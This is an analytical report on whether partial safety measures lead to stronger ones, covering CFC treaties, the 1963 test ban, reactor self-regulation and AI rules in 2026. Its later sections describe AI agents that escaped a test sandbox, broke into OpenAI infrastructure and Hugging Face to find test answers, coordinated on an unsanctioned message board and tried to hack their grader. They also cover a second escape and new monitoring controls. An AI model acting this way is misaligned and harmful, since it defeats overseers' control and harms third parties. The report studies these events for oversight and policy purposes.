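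A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that gives fewer false answers is safer in some uses, whatever the reason for the improvement. But if the score would have risen anyway, a safety team that works on it adds little, and its researchers could have done more good elsewhere. Ren and co-authors recommended measuring safety properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

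Even those measurements can mislead if a model recognises the test. People also apply the term "safety-washing" to companies' announcements. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic's announcement was an example, since the company might just have finished training one set of models and have been about to refine them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception.

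### Anthropic's staff transfer

Alongside that delay, Anthropic announced that it is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This move bears more directly on crowding out than the delay does. The employees come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable and run them. In recent months, the company had already moved dozens of people from the same teams to alignment and security work indefinitely.

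Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people from capability teams to building safeguards is good evidence that the number of people working on safety is not fixed, at least inside a large company. The group equals about 8 percent of the estimated number of safety researchers in the world in 2025. Because they came from capability teams, building safeguards did not take them away from alignment theory. Another LessWrong commenter listed the transfer among Anthropic's "costly actions", since the company gives up some capability work to make it.

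Money does not seem to have been the main limit either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its computing commitments of roughly $800 billion limit how freely it can spend that money, but the salaries of a few hundred more alignment researchers would be tiny compared with either the cash or the commitments. Skilled people, computing power and managers' attention are probably scarcer than money.

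It is much less clear how many of the transferred staff will work towards a fundamental solution, and Rojas gives no breakdown. Security, monitoring and safeguards are partial mitigations. Alignment could include fundamental research, but Anthropic's page about its alignment team, *Alignment*, mostly covers training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, shaping its character, testing it and building safety structures around it. Mowshowitz found that the company's share filing also treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

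People who have spent years training and running large models are also likely to be most useful on similar work, such as better training data or faster monitors. If a quarter of 100 transferred employees went to alignment, and a fifth of those worked on methods for systems that humans cannot check, that would be five people. The five programmes above are so small that five people would equal about 6 percent of their researchers.

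Transferring more than 100 people to safety could still crowd out fundamental work later. Chater and Loewenstein cite research on "single-action bias", in which people who have done one thing about a danger feel less need to do another, even if the first was not the most effective. A company that has made such a transfer may likewise feel less need for a long-term theory group. But it may also find that it needs one, once more of its best engineers work on problems that their current methods cannot solve.

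## Ozone treaties, nuclear test bans and reactor safety as stepping stones

Some partial measures have led to deeper ones, and others have not. Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals became a ban within a few years. A partial ban on nuclear tests stayed partial for more than three decades. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation grew stricter over time but never replaced public regulation.

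### How a partial measure can lead to a stronger one

A partial measure can make further steps easier in at least five ways:

- Countries or companies start to report what they are doing, so everyone can see how much of the problem remains.
- Experts meet regularly and recommend what to do next.
- Some companies or governments come to gain from stricter rules and lobby for them.
- Limits on a harmful product create a market for substitutes, which get cheaper as firms make more of them.
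- A routine for revising the rules lets the parties tighten them without negotiating from the beginning.

A partial measure can instead prevent a stronger one by removing the harm people can see, and with it the public pressure to do more. This is the political form of crowding out, which appeared on a small scale in the carbon tax experiments.

Both mechanisms can operate at once, with experts preparing the next step while voters lose interest in it. The loss of interest does less damage if officials can take that step under existing powers than if it needs a new political fight.

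### From a freeze on CFCs to a ban

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which a United Nations handbook calls the starting point of global cooperation on the ozone layer. The convention obliged them to take "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical.

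The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set limits. Under the original text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), countries had to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth and finally by half. The parties could cancel the last cut by a two-thirds vote if that majority also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. Countries only had to freeze their consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could wait ten more years to comply.

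These limits soon looked too weak. In June 1990, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the parties at their meeting in London that scientific, industrial and government committees all accepted that a freeze and a halving would not save the ozone layer. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), he said the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped at once.

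The parties agreed in London to end consumption of the five CFCs by 2000 and to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting*, 1990). In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the end date to 1996.

| Agreement | Limit on the five main CFCs, as a share of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
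| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The London meeting took place three years before the first cut in the Montreal schedule was due. At that point, countries only had to stop increasing their consumption. The Protocol therefore contributed to a ban through its procedures and through what companies expected to happen next, since it could not yet have shown that deep cuts worked.

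One procedure required the parties to reassess the limits, starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. Each country also had to report its production, imports and exports every year.

Another was a quick way to act on the reviews. The parties could change the limits on any chemical the treaty already covered, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of parties representing at least half of total consumption. The new limits bound every party, including any that had voted against them, and normally took effect six months after formal notice. Larger changes required amendments, which took effect only after enough governments had ratified them.

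The London meeting used both routes, and the quick one took effect about 17 months sooner. The tighter limits on the original chemicals took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992. It extended controls to more CFCs and to two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and created a fund to help developing countries comply, as IEA's *Montreal Protocol* summarises.

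The Protocol also gave countries a reason to join. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, a member's exports to non-members counted towards its own consumption limit, so companies that exported CFCs had an interest in their customers' governments joining. By the London meeting, the 60 parties accounted for more than 90 percent of production and consumption. Tolba worried mainly about the countries still outside, two of which together had over a third of the world's population, and the fund was largely a way to bring them in.

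### Substitutes, and whether a stronger first treaty was possible

Delegates in London reported that deadlines had encouraged industry to look for CFC replacements. Many rich countries were ahead of schedule, and some wanted to end CFC use by 1997. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company that has invested in a substitute gains from a ban on the older product, which might otherwise undercut the substitute on price. So the treaty helped create a situation where some of the firms with most to lose from regulation could profit from it.

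The Protocol was not the only cause. DuPont made its announcement just after a scientific panel reported falling ozone levels, and it might have reached the same decision without the Protocol. But a company is more likely to pay for new factories if it knows its competitors will also have to stop selling the old chemical.

Some CFC substitutes were themselves partial measures. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. As later amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits HCFCs from 1996 and cuts them in stages to zero in 2030. Firms could begin replacing CFCs before anyone had a perfect alternative, and the parties then used the same treaty to phase out HCFCs.

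A stronger treaty was conceivable in 1987, since the United States had at first sought cuts of about 95 percent, which the European Community resisted. But the strongest evidence came after the signing. The World Meteorological Organization told the London meeting that an assessment in 1988 and 1989 had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses and found that ozone was also declining over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. A ban in 1987 would have required governments to accept a much larger cost on weaker evidence.

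Without the half-measure, governments might have agreed to a full phase-out in 1987. In that case, the half-measure delayed the agreement by less than three years, the time between the Montreal and London meetings. But if governments would otherwise have signed nothing in 1987, then the half-measure probably saved time, because they would have reached 1990 without the expert panels, the reporting rules or the quick procedure. The wait did do harm. One group of observers in London complained that the measures under discussion would let pollution levels rise by 50 percent before the phase-out was complete.

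### What the 1963 test ban left out

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. In the preamble, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the three governments committed to keep negotiating until all tests ended.

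They had been trying to agree on a full ban since 1958. The obstacle was that instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By the end, they differed mainly on whether to allow three inspections or seven, according to the United Nations' *Developments since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994).

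The gap was wider than those numbers suggest. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to show that President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hated the idea of any inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. On the American side, opposition from the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed a treaty in the Senate.

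A mistake by US Air Force analysts made the dispute worse. After a series of underground tests in 1958, they concluded that many more earthquakes would look like nuclear explosions than experts had thought, because they had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years, during which it strengthened the case for more inspections.

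A partial ban avoided the problem because each country could detect the prohibited tests from outside. The Arms Control Association recounts that Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963 for this reason.

The treaty did much to reduce fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions above ground. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, but France and China never signed and continued until the mid-1970s and 1980, respectively.

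The treaty did little to limit the weapons themselves. By the UN paper's count, there were 579 tests before the treaty and about 2,040 by mid-1994, which leaves roughly 1,460 afterwards. About 70 of these were French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere, so nearly 1,400 took place underground. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

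The deal that got the partial test ban treaty through the Senate also protected nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty only if the White House met their conditions on further tests and better monitoring of other countries. The treaty left weapons laboratories with a busy underground programme to defend, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave some chemical companies a reason to want a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals.

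### What happened to public concern

Fallout had made nuclear testing a personal worry for millions of people. By 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was turning up in wheat and milk. Late that year, 77 percent of Americans wanted the temporary halt in testing to continue. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy drew thousands to their rallies.

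Public concern about nuclear weapons faded quickly after the test ban treaty. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965, and the issue then disappeared from the list of urgent problems. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

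The timing fits the rival mechanism well, but Boyer gives several explanations. The treaty and later agreements created an appearance of progress. People could no longer see or feel the tests, so they were no longer reminded of the danger. Publicity about nuclear power made the atom seem more benign, and nuclear strategy became too technical for most citizens to follow. Relations between the superpowers also improved, which gave people some reason to be less afraid. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many campaigners were exhausted after a decade of protest. From the mid-1960s, the Vietnam War also took up much of the peace movement's energy.

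The polls can't separate these causes. Between 1959 and 1965, Americans lived through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises and then saw tension ease, which could have lowered the figure even without a treaty. Still, the treaty contributed to at least two of the causes Boyer lists, because it moved the explosions out of sight and encouraged people to think governments were dealing with the problem.

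### The long route to a full ban

Some steps did follow the partial ban. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, repeated the aim of ending all tests, and St. Louis Public Radio (2013) credits the partial ban with helping to bring that treaty about. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit still allowed most of the development work they wanted to do.

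The most useful step towards a full ban came in 1976, when negotiators in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect secret tests. The group ran a trial exchange of data in 1984 and a full-scale one in 1991. An expert group like this can turn a partial measure into a stepping stone, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not require one, and the group started 13 years after it.

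Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States made good progress on a full ban on nuclear tests in talks that ended in 1980. Relations then deteriorated, and the US government began to describe a full ban as only a long-term objective.

At a conference in January 1991, a majority of countries tried to turn the partial treaty into a full one by amending it. An amendment needed the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each block it. The conference ended with a decision to continue consultations, which passed by 74 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States voting against.

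The end of the Cold War finally made it possible to negotiate a comprehensive test ban. Several nuclear powers stopped testing voluntarily, and formal negotiations began in 1994. India blocked the resulting text in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters planned to take it to the UN General Assembly instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Powers Vow to Surmount India's Veto of Test Ban*. The Assembly adopted it the next month, and all five long-established nuclear powers signed it.

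The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not come into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. In October 1999, 92 countries met in Vienna and urged the rest to join, as Rebecca Johnson describes in *Spotlight on the CTBT*. The US Senate rejected the treaty within days. China has signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, in the twenty years after countries began to sign the treaty, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out nuclear test explosions.

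### Whether the partial ban delayed the full one

Critics of the partial ban argue that it removed the public's main reason for opposing tests, fallout, but left the military reason for testing intact and did not limit the arms race. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Burr and Montford write that the treaty made underground tests routine.

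Higuchi stresses in *Political Fallout* that the Partial Test Ban Treaty was also meant to stop radioactive pollution. That helps explain why support for going further collapsed. The treaty was only a partial measure for people worried about bombs, but it nearly solved the problem for parents worried about strontium in milk, who had little left to demand.

The main counterargument is that no full ban was available in 1963. Negotiators turned to the partial treaty because they had already failed to agree on inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* adds that experts were not sure they could detect secret underground tests. If the alternative was no treaty, the partial ban prevented a lot of fallout and did not displace a full ban at the time.

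The partial test ban could still have delayed a full ban by weakening the pressure to solve the inspection problem. The 13-year gap before the scientific group began work is consistent with this. But public pressure alone might not have been enough. A large movement against nuclear weapons returned in the early 1980s, yet governments did not agree on a full ban until after the rivalry between the superpowers had ended.

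The partial ban seems unlikely to have prevented a full ban in 1963. It more plausibly slowed progress toward one during the later 1960s and early 1970s, when superpower relations were fairly good and few voters were asking for further limits. Nobody can say how many years any delay lasted.

### Reactor operators that police one another

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

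The nuclear companies' motive was largely self-interest. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and Congress against every plant, so each company had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other companies, to evaluate each plant about every two years. It also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and passes on the lessons, and it accredits training programmes. It cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its influence comes from three other sources:

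- Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, which embarrasses those with poor ratings in front of their peers.
- The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.
- The NRC can shut down a plant that the industry fails to correct.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the last of these mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's peer pressure worked only after that order, when it told the company that its senior management was at fault. The chairman and president left the following year.

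The measured performance of American reactors improved greatly between 1980 and the late 1990s. The average reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation to fewer than one, and the share of potential output that reactors produced rose from under 60 percent to well over 80 percent.

INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earned more when their reactors ran reliably. Fewer shutdowns also do not prove that a meltdown became less likely. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time, and the plant's routine performance figures had looked good.

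Training is the clearest case of INPO's work affecting public rules. In 1982, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training plant staff. The NRC decided in 1985 to rely on INPO's accreditation programme instead of writing a binding rule. A federal court ruled in 1990 that this did not satisfy the law, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. INPO's programme had taken the place of a public rule for several years, but it had also tested an approach to training that the NRC made compulsory once a lawsuit had forced it to write the rule.

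INPO's standards rose over time, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world founded a similar association. But better operation was a partial measure, and it did not lead to the more fundamental fix of replacing existing reactors with designs that could not melt down.

### Why some measures tightened and one stalled

| | Ozone limits | Partial test ban | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
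| Regular review | Expert panels at least every four years | None required | Plant evaluations about every two years |
| Who could block tighter rules | No single country, for listed chemicals | Any of the three original parties | No single company |
| Visible harm afterwards | Ozone hole remained | Most fallout ended | Failures reported and shared |
| Effect on powerful interests | Makers of substitutes gained from a ban | Militaries kept testing | One company's accident threatened all |

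A regular procedure for tightening the rules helped in the ozone and reactor cases, but it probably was not enough on its own. If the 1963 test ban treaty had allowed amendment by a two-thirds vote, the other parties could have outvoted the United States and Britain in 1991. Either country could then have left with three months' notice, so a voting rule works only on governments that would rather accept a stricter agreement than leave.

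Interests seem to have mattered more, and substitutes changed them. Ending CFC use became much less costly once companies had substitutes to sell. In the 1960s, weapons designers had no good replacement for test explosions. By the 1990s, the United States was investing heavily in computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its weapons without test explosions, which made a full ban easier for its government to accept.

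The cases also differ in how visible the remaining harm was. After the Montreal Protocol, the unsolved problem stayed in view because the ozone hole was still there and scientists measured it every year. The partial test ban removed the harm that people could detect in their food but left the testing that was hidden underground. A measure that fixes the visible part of a problem first may need something like compulsory reporting to keep attention on the rest.

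These explanations come from only three cases with known outcomes, and differences between a success and a failure are easy to find after the fact. The ozone treaties are famous because they worked. A fairer test would start with every partial treaty signed in a given period, record each one's design at signing, and count how many were later strengthened by governments.

Several delegates in London hoped that success on ozone would lead to similar action on global warming, and governments copied much of the ozone treaties' design. They signed a framework convention on climate in 1992 and added binding limits for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, with regular reporting, scientific assessments and a plan to negotiate further cuts. The United States never ratified the Protocol, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets after the first period ended in 2012.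 Replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the borrowed procedures did not change that.

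## How company safeguards and public failures have shaped AI rules

The European Union adopted binding rules for the most capable AI models in 2024, California followed in 2025, and in 2026 the companies that build those models asked for more rules. One explanation is that partial measures made this possible, as reporting duties and expert panels did for the ban on CFCs. On this view, companies' voluntary safety policies gave lawmakers something to copy and created a group of people who could check compliance. The rival explanation is that reform needed a frightening public failure, which came in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

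If company policies built the capacity for reform, we would expect new rules to reuse what companies already do, and some to appear before any serious failure. If failures forced reform, we would expect new rules to cluster after a failure and address what went wrong. Both explanations could be partly right, since a failure can make people want to act while earlier work determines what they can do.

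### From company policies to legal duties

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in 2023. A developer with such a policy names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to having certain safeguards ready by the time a model reaches them. Anthropic adopted one that year, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish similar policies.

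California and the European Union then made parts of this practice compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from 2025 describes how to meet those duties. Developers that choose not to sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

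In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both. OpenAI acknowledges METR's proposal as one of the document's sources, and most of the framework describes things that developers were already doing in some form.

| Company practice | Legal role in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Serves as the framework California requires and as the public summary the EU Code requires |
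| Ranking models by dangerous capability | Method for assessing catastrophic risk (California) and systemic risk (EU) |
| Publishing safety results for new models | Transparency reports (California) and model reports (EU), with a check every six months on whether the most capable models need an updated report |
| Investigating incidents internally | Reports to the authorities when an incident meets the legal criteria |
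| Revising the policy | A review at least every 12 months, and publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

A partial law can also restore something that a company has removed from a voluntary policy. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers that its policy tracks. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the subject is back in the May 2026 document, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

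Both sets of rules came before the July incident and reuse company practices, which favours the capacity explanation. New York's governor also signed a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The Californian case can also be read less favourably. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Company policies may have made a disclosure law look sufficient, which would be crowding out. But SB 1047 had already failed, so SB 53 may have been the most that California could pass, just as the partial test ban was probably the most that the superpowers could agree to in 1963.

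### Promises that stayed outside the law

The May framework is weakest on internal use, where the July incident later happened. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which leaves independent evaluation optional.

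OpenAI's strictest promise is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, which requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI says the framework goes beyond current legal requirements in places, so it can weaken those parts without breaking either law.

SB 53 may even encourage developers to keep such promises separate. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less in it. There is no evidence that OpenAI divided its documents for this reason. OpenAI says the two documents use different definitions, and that the legal one depends on thresholds of computing power.

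Some voluntary promises did get weaker. In 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop dangerous training. OpenAI reportedly dismantled its Preparedness team in August, three months after naming the team's head among the people who could propose changes to its legal framework. A company can move a team's work elsewhere, so the effect on safety is hard to judge from outside. But both changes count against the idea that voluntary measures lead steadily to stronger ones. Legal duties to publish and report do not require a company to keep a particular team or to stop training.

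### The July incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion that it said an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI then identified itself as the source, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well these models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards because a model that refuses dangerous requests doesn't show what it can do. The models got out of the isolated test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to their test and took tens of thousands of automated actions.

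Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk then investigated what the models had been thinking and doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) draws on this investigation to compare the agents to a fanatically devoted collective. He writes that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that they tried to hack the program that graded their work.

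OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, credited it with some good practical steps but found that it mostly confirmed what people already knew. He saw little reflection on how the company made decisions or on its approach to alignment. He thought METR's account was far more revealing, and that it matched the predictions of people worried about misalignment more closely than even he had expected.

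### Whether earlier safeguards exposed the failure or allowed it

The victim, not OpenAI's monitoring, first brought the incident to public attention. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

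Better coverage might not have been enough, because OpenAI already had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

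The earlier escapes resemble the years of seal erosion before the Challenger disaster. They were survivable failures, and people inside the company could have learned from them. They were not warning failures in the sense used here, because they were not visible to anyone who would have made OpenAI change course. In July, by contrast, another company had suffered the harm and said so.

Outside evaluators did more to explain the failure than to reveal it. To reconstruct the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, investigators needed records of that reasoning, access to those records, and experience with this kind of evidence. METR had gained much of its experience from years of testing models for the developers' voluntary policies. Without that experience, the public would have depended on OpenAI's own account. Capacity was also limited, as two METR staff members and one contractor from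 Redwood Research did the investigation.

Isolation is the safeguard most likely to have let OpenAI go further than it otherwise would have, because it seemed strong enough to justify weakening another safeguard. Few companies would test a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards on an open network. In its May framework, OpenAI had listed isolated execution, with outside connections restricted by default, among its security controls.

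Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose training a model to refuse dangerous actions stops 90 percent of escape attempts, isolation stops 99 percent, and the two fail independently. With both, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A developer that removes the refusals expects one in 100 to succeed, which it may consider acceptable for a short test. But if isolation actually stops only 80 percent, one in five succeeds, twice the rate for a model with its refusals intact and no isolation.

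This is risk compensation, although OpenAI ran the test to learn how dangerous its models were, and that information was supposed to guide its safety decisions. There is also no sign that the company would have trained weaker models if it had trusted its isolation less, given the strong pressure from its rivals. Trust in its isolation helps explain why a dangerous test went ahead in July, but explains much less about why such capable models existed by then.

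### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed its projects one at a time to decide which could resume. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the July intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

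This is good evidence for the capacity explanation, because OpenAI followed a promise it had made voluntarily, well before the incident at Hugging Face, about what to do when a test result came back high. The timing weakens that evidence. OpenAI applied the promise three weeks after the most embarrassing failure in its history, and nobody can say whether it would have been as strict otherwise.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company gave the Hugging Face incident, Astra's test results and rapid progress in its internal research as its reasons.

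The new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

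OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. A company that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything would use about a sixth of the total on monitoring, leaving less for capability research. OpenAI also writes that its new security requirements caused great delays.

Alignment research may have been delayed less than other work. OpenAI gave safety and alignment projects priority when it moved research into the newly secured environments, so those projects were due to restart first. A slowdown managed this way can delay dangerous systems more than it delays a fundamental solution. However, OpenAI did not publish how much alignment work was delayed or for how long.

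The company also began applying its alignment training at more stages of development. This could remove misalignment earlier, but it could also teach models to hide it, especially if the training closely resembles the tests. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity offer some protection because they do not depend entirely on its visible behavior.

A second escape tested the new arrangements in September, when an agent got past its isolation. This time OpenAI's own monitoring detected the failure within minutes, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Under the August rules, staff should have paused it much sooner if the first alert was of the most serious kind. Either the system gave the alert a lower priority or staff did not follow the rule.

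OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published its guidelines on safety cases, which argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. This requirement would put the burden on developers to show that it is safe enough to continue, whereas before the Challenger disaster the burden had drifted towards showing that it was unsafe to launch.

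### Amodei's September essay

In September, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave.

He conceded that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried about what more capable agents with the same misalignment would do. He thought that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

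Amodei also explained why he now favours slowing down, although he saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, deceive people well or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

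If this is right, a pause is most useful once models are capable enough to show the relevant faults but not yet capable enough to do irreversible damage. MIRI would reply that the worst faults appear only in systems that can take over, in which case there may be no such period. Amodei's argument does not rule this out, but the July incident suggests that some of the predicted faults appear earlier than MIRI's argument requires.

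His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Embedded evaluators would come from an outside body such as METR and have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

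This measure fits the failures that preceded the July incident unusually well. OpenAI had warning signs and did not act on them, and an evaluator with a duty to report could have told someone outside the company. The measure works only if evaluators can see the relevant records and publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission. It would also need many more qualified people than the three who investigated in August.

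### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

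- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- A committee of independent board members to oversee the whole arrangement.

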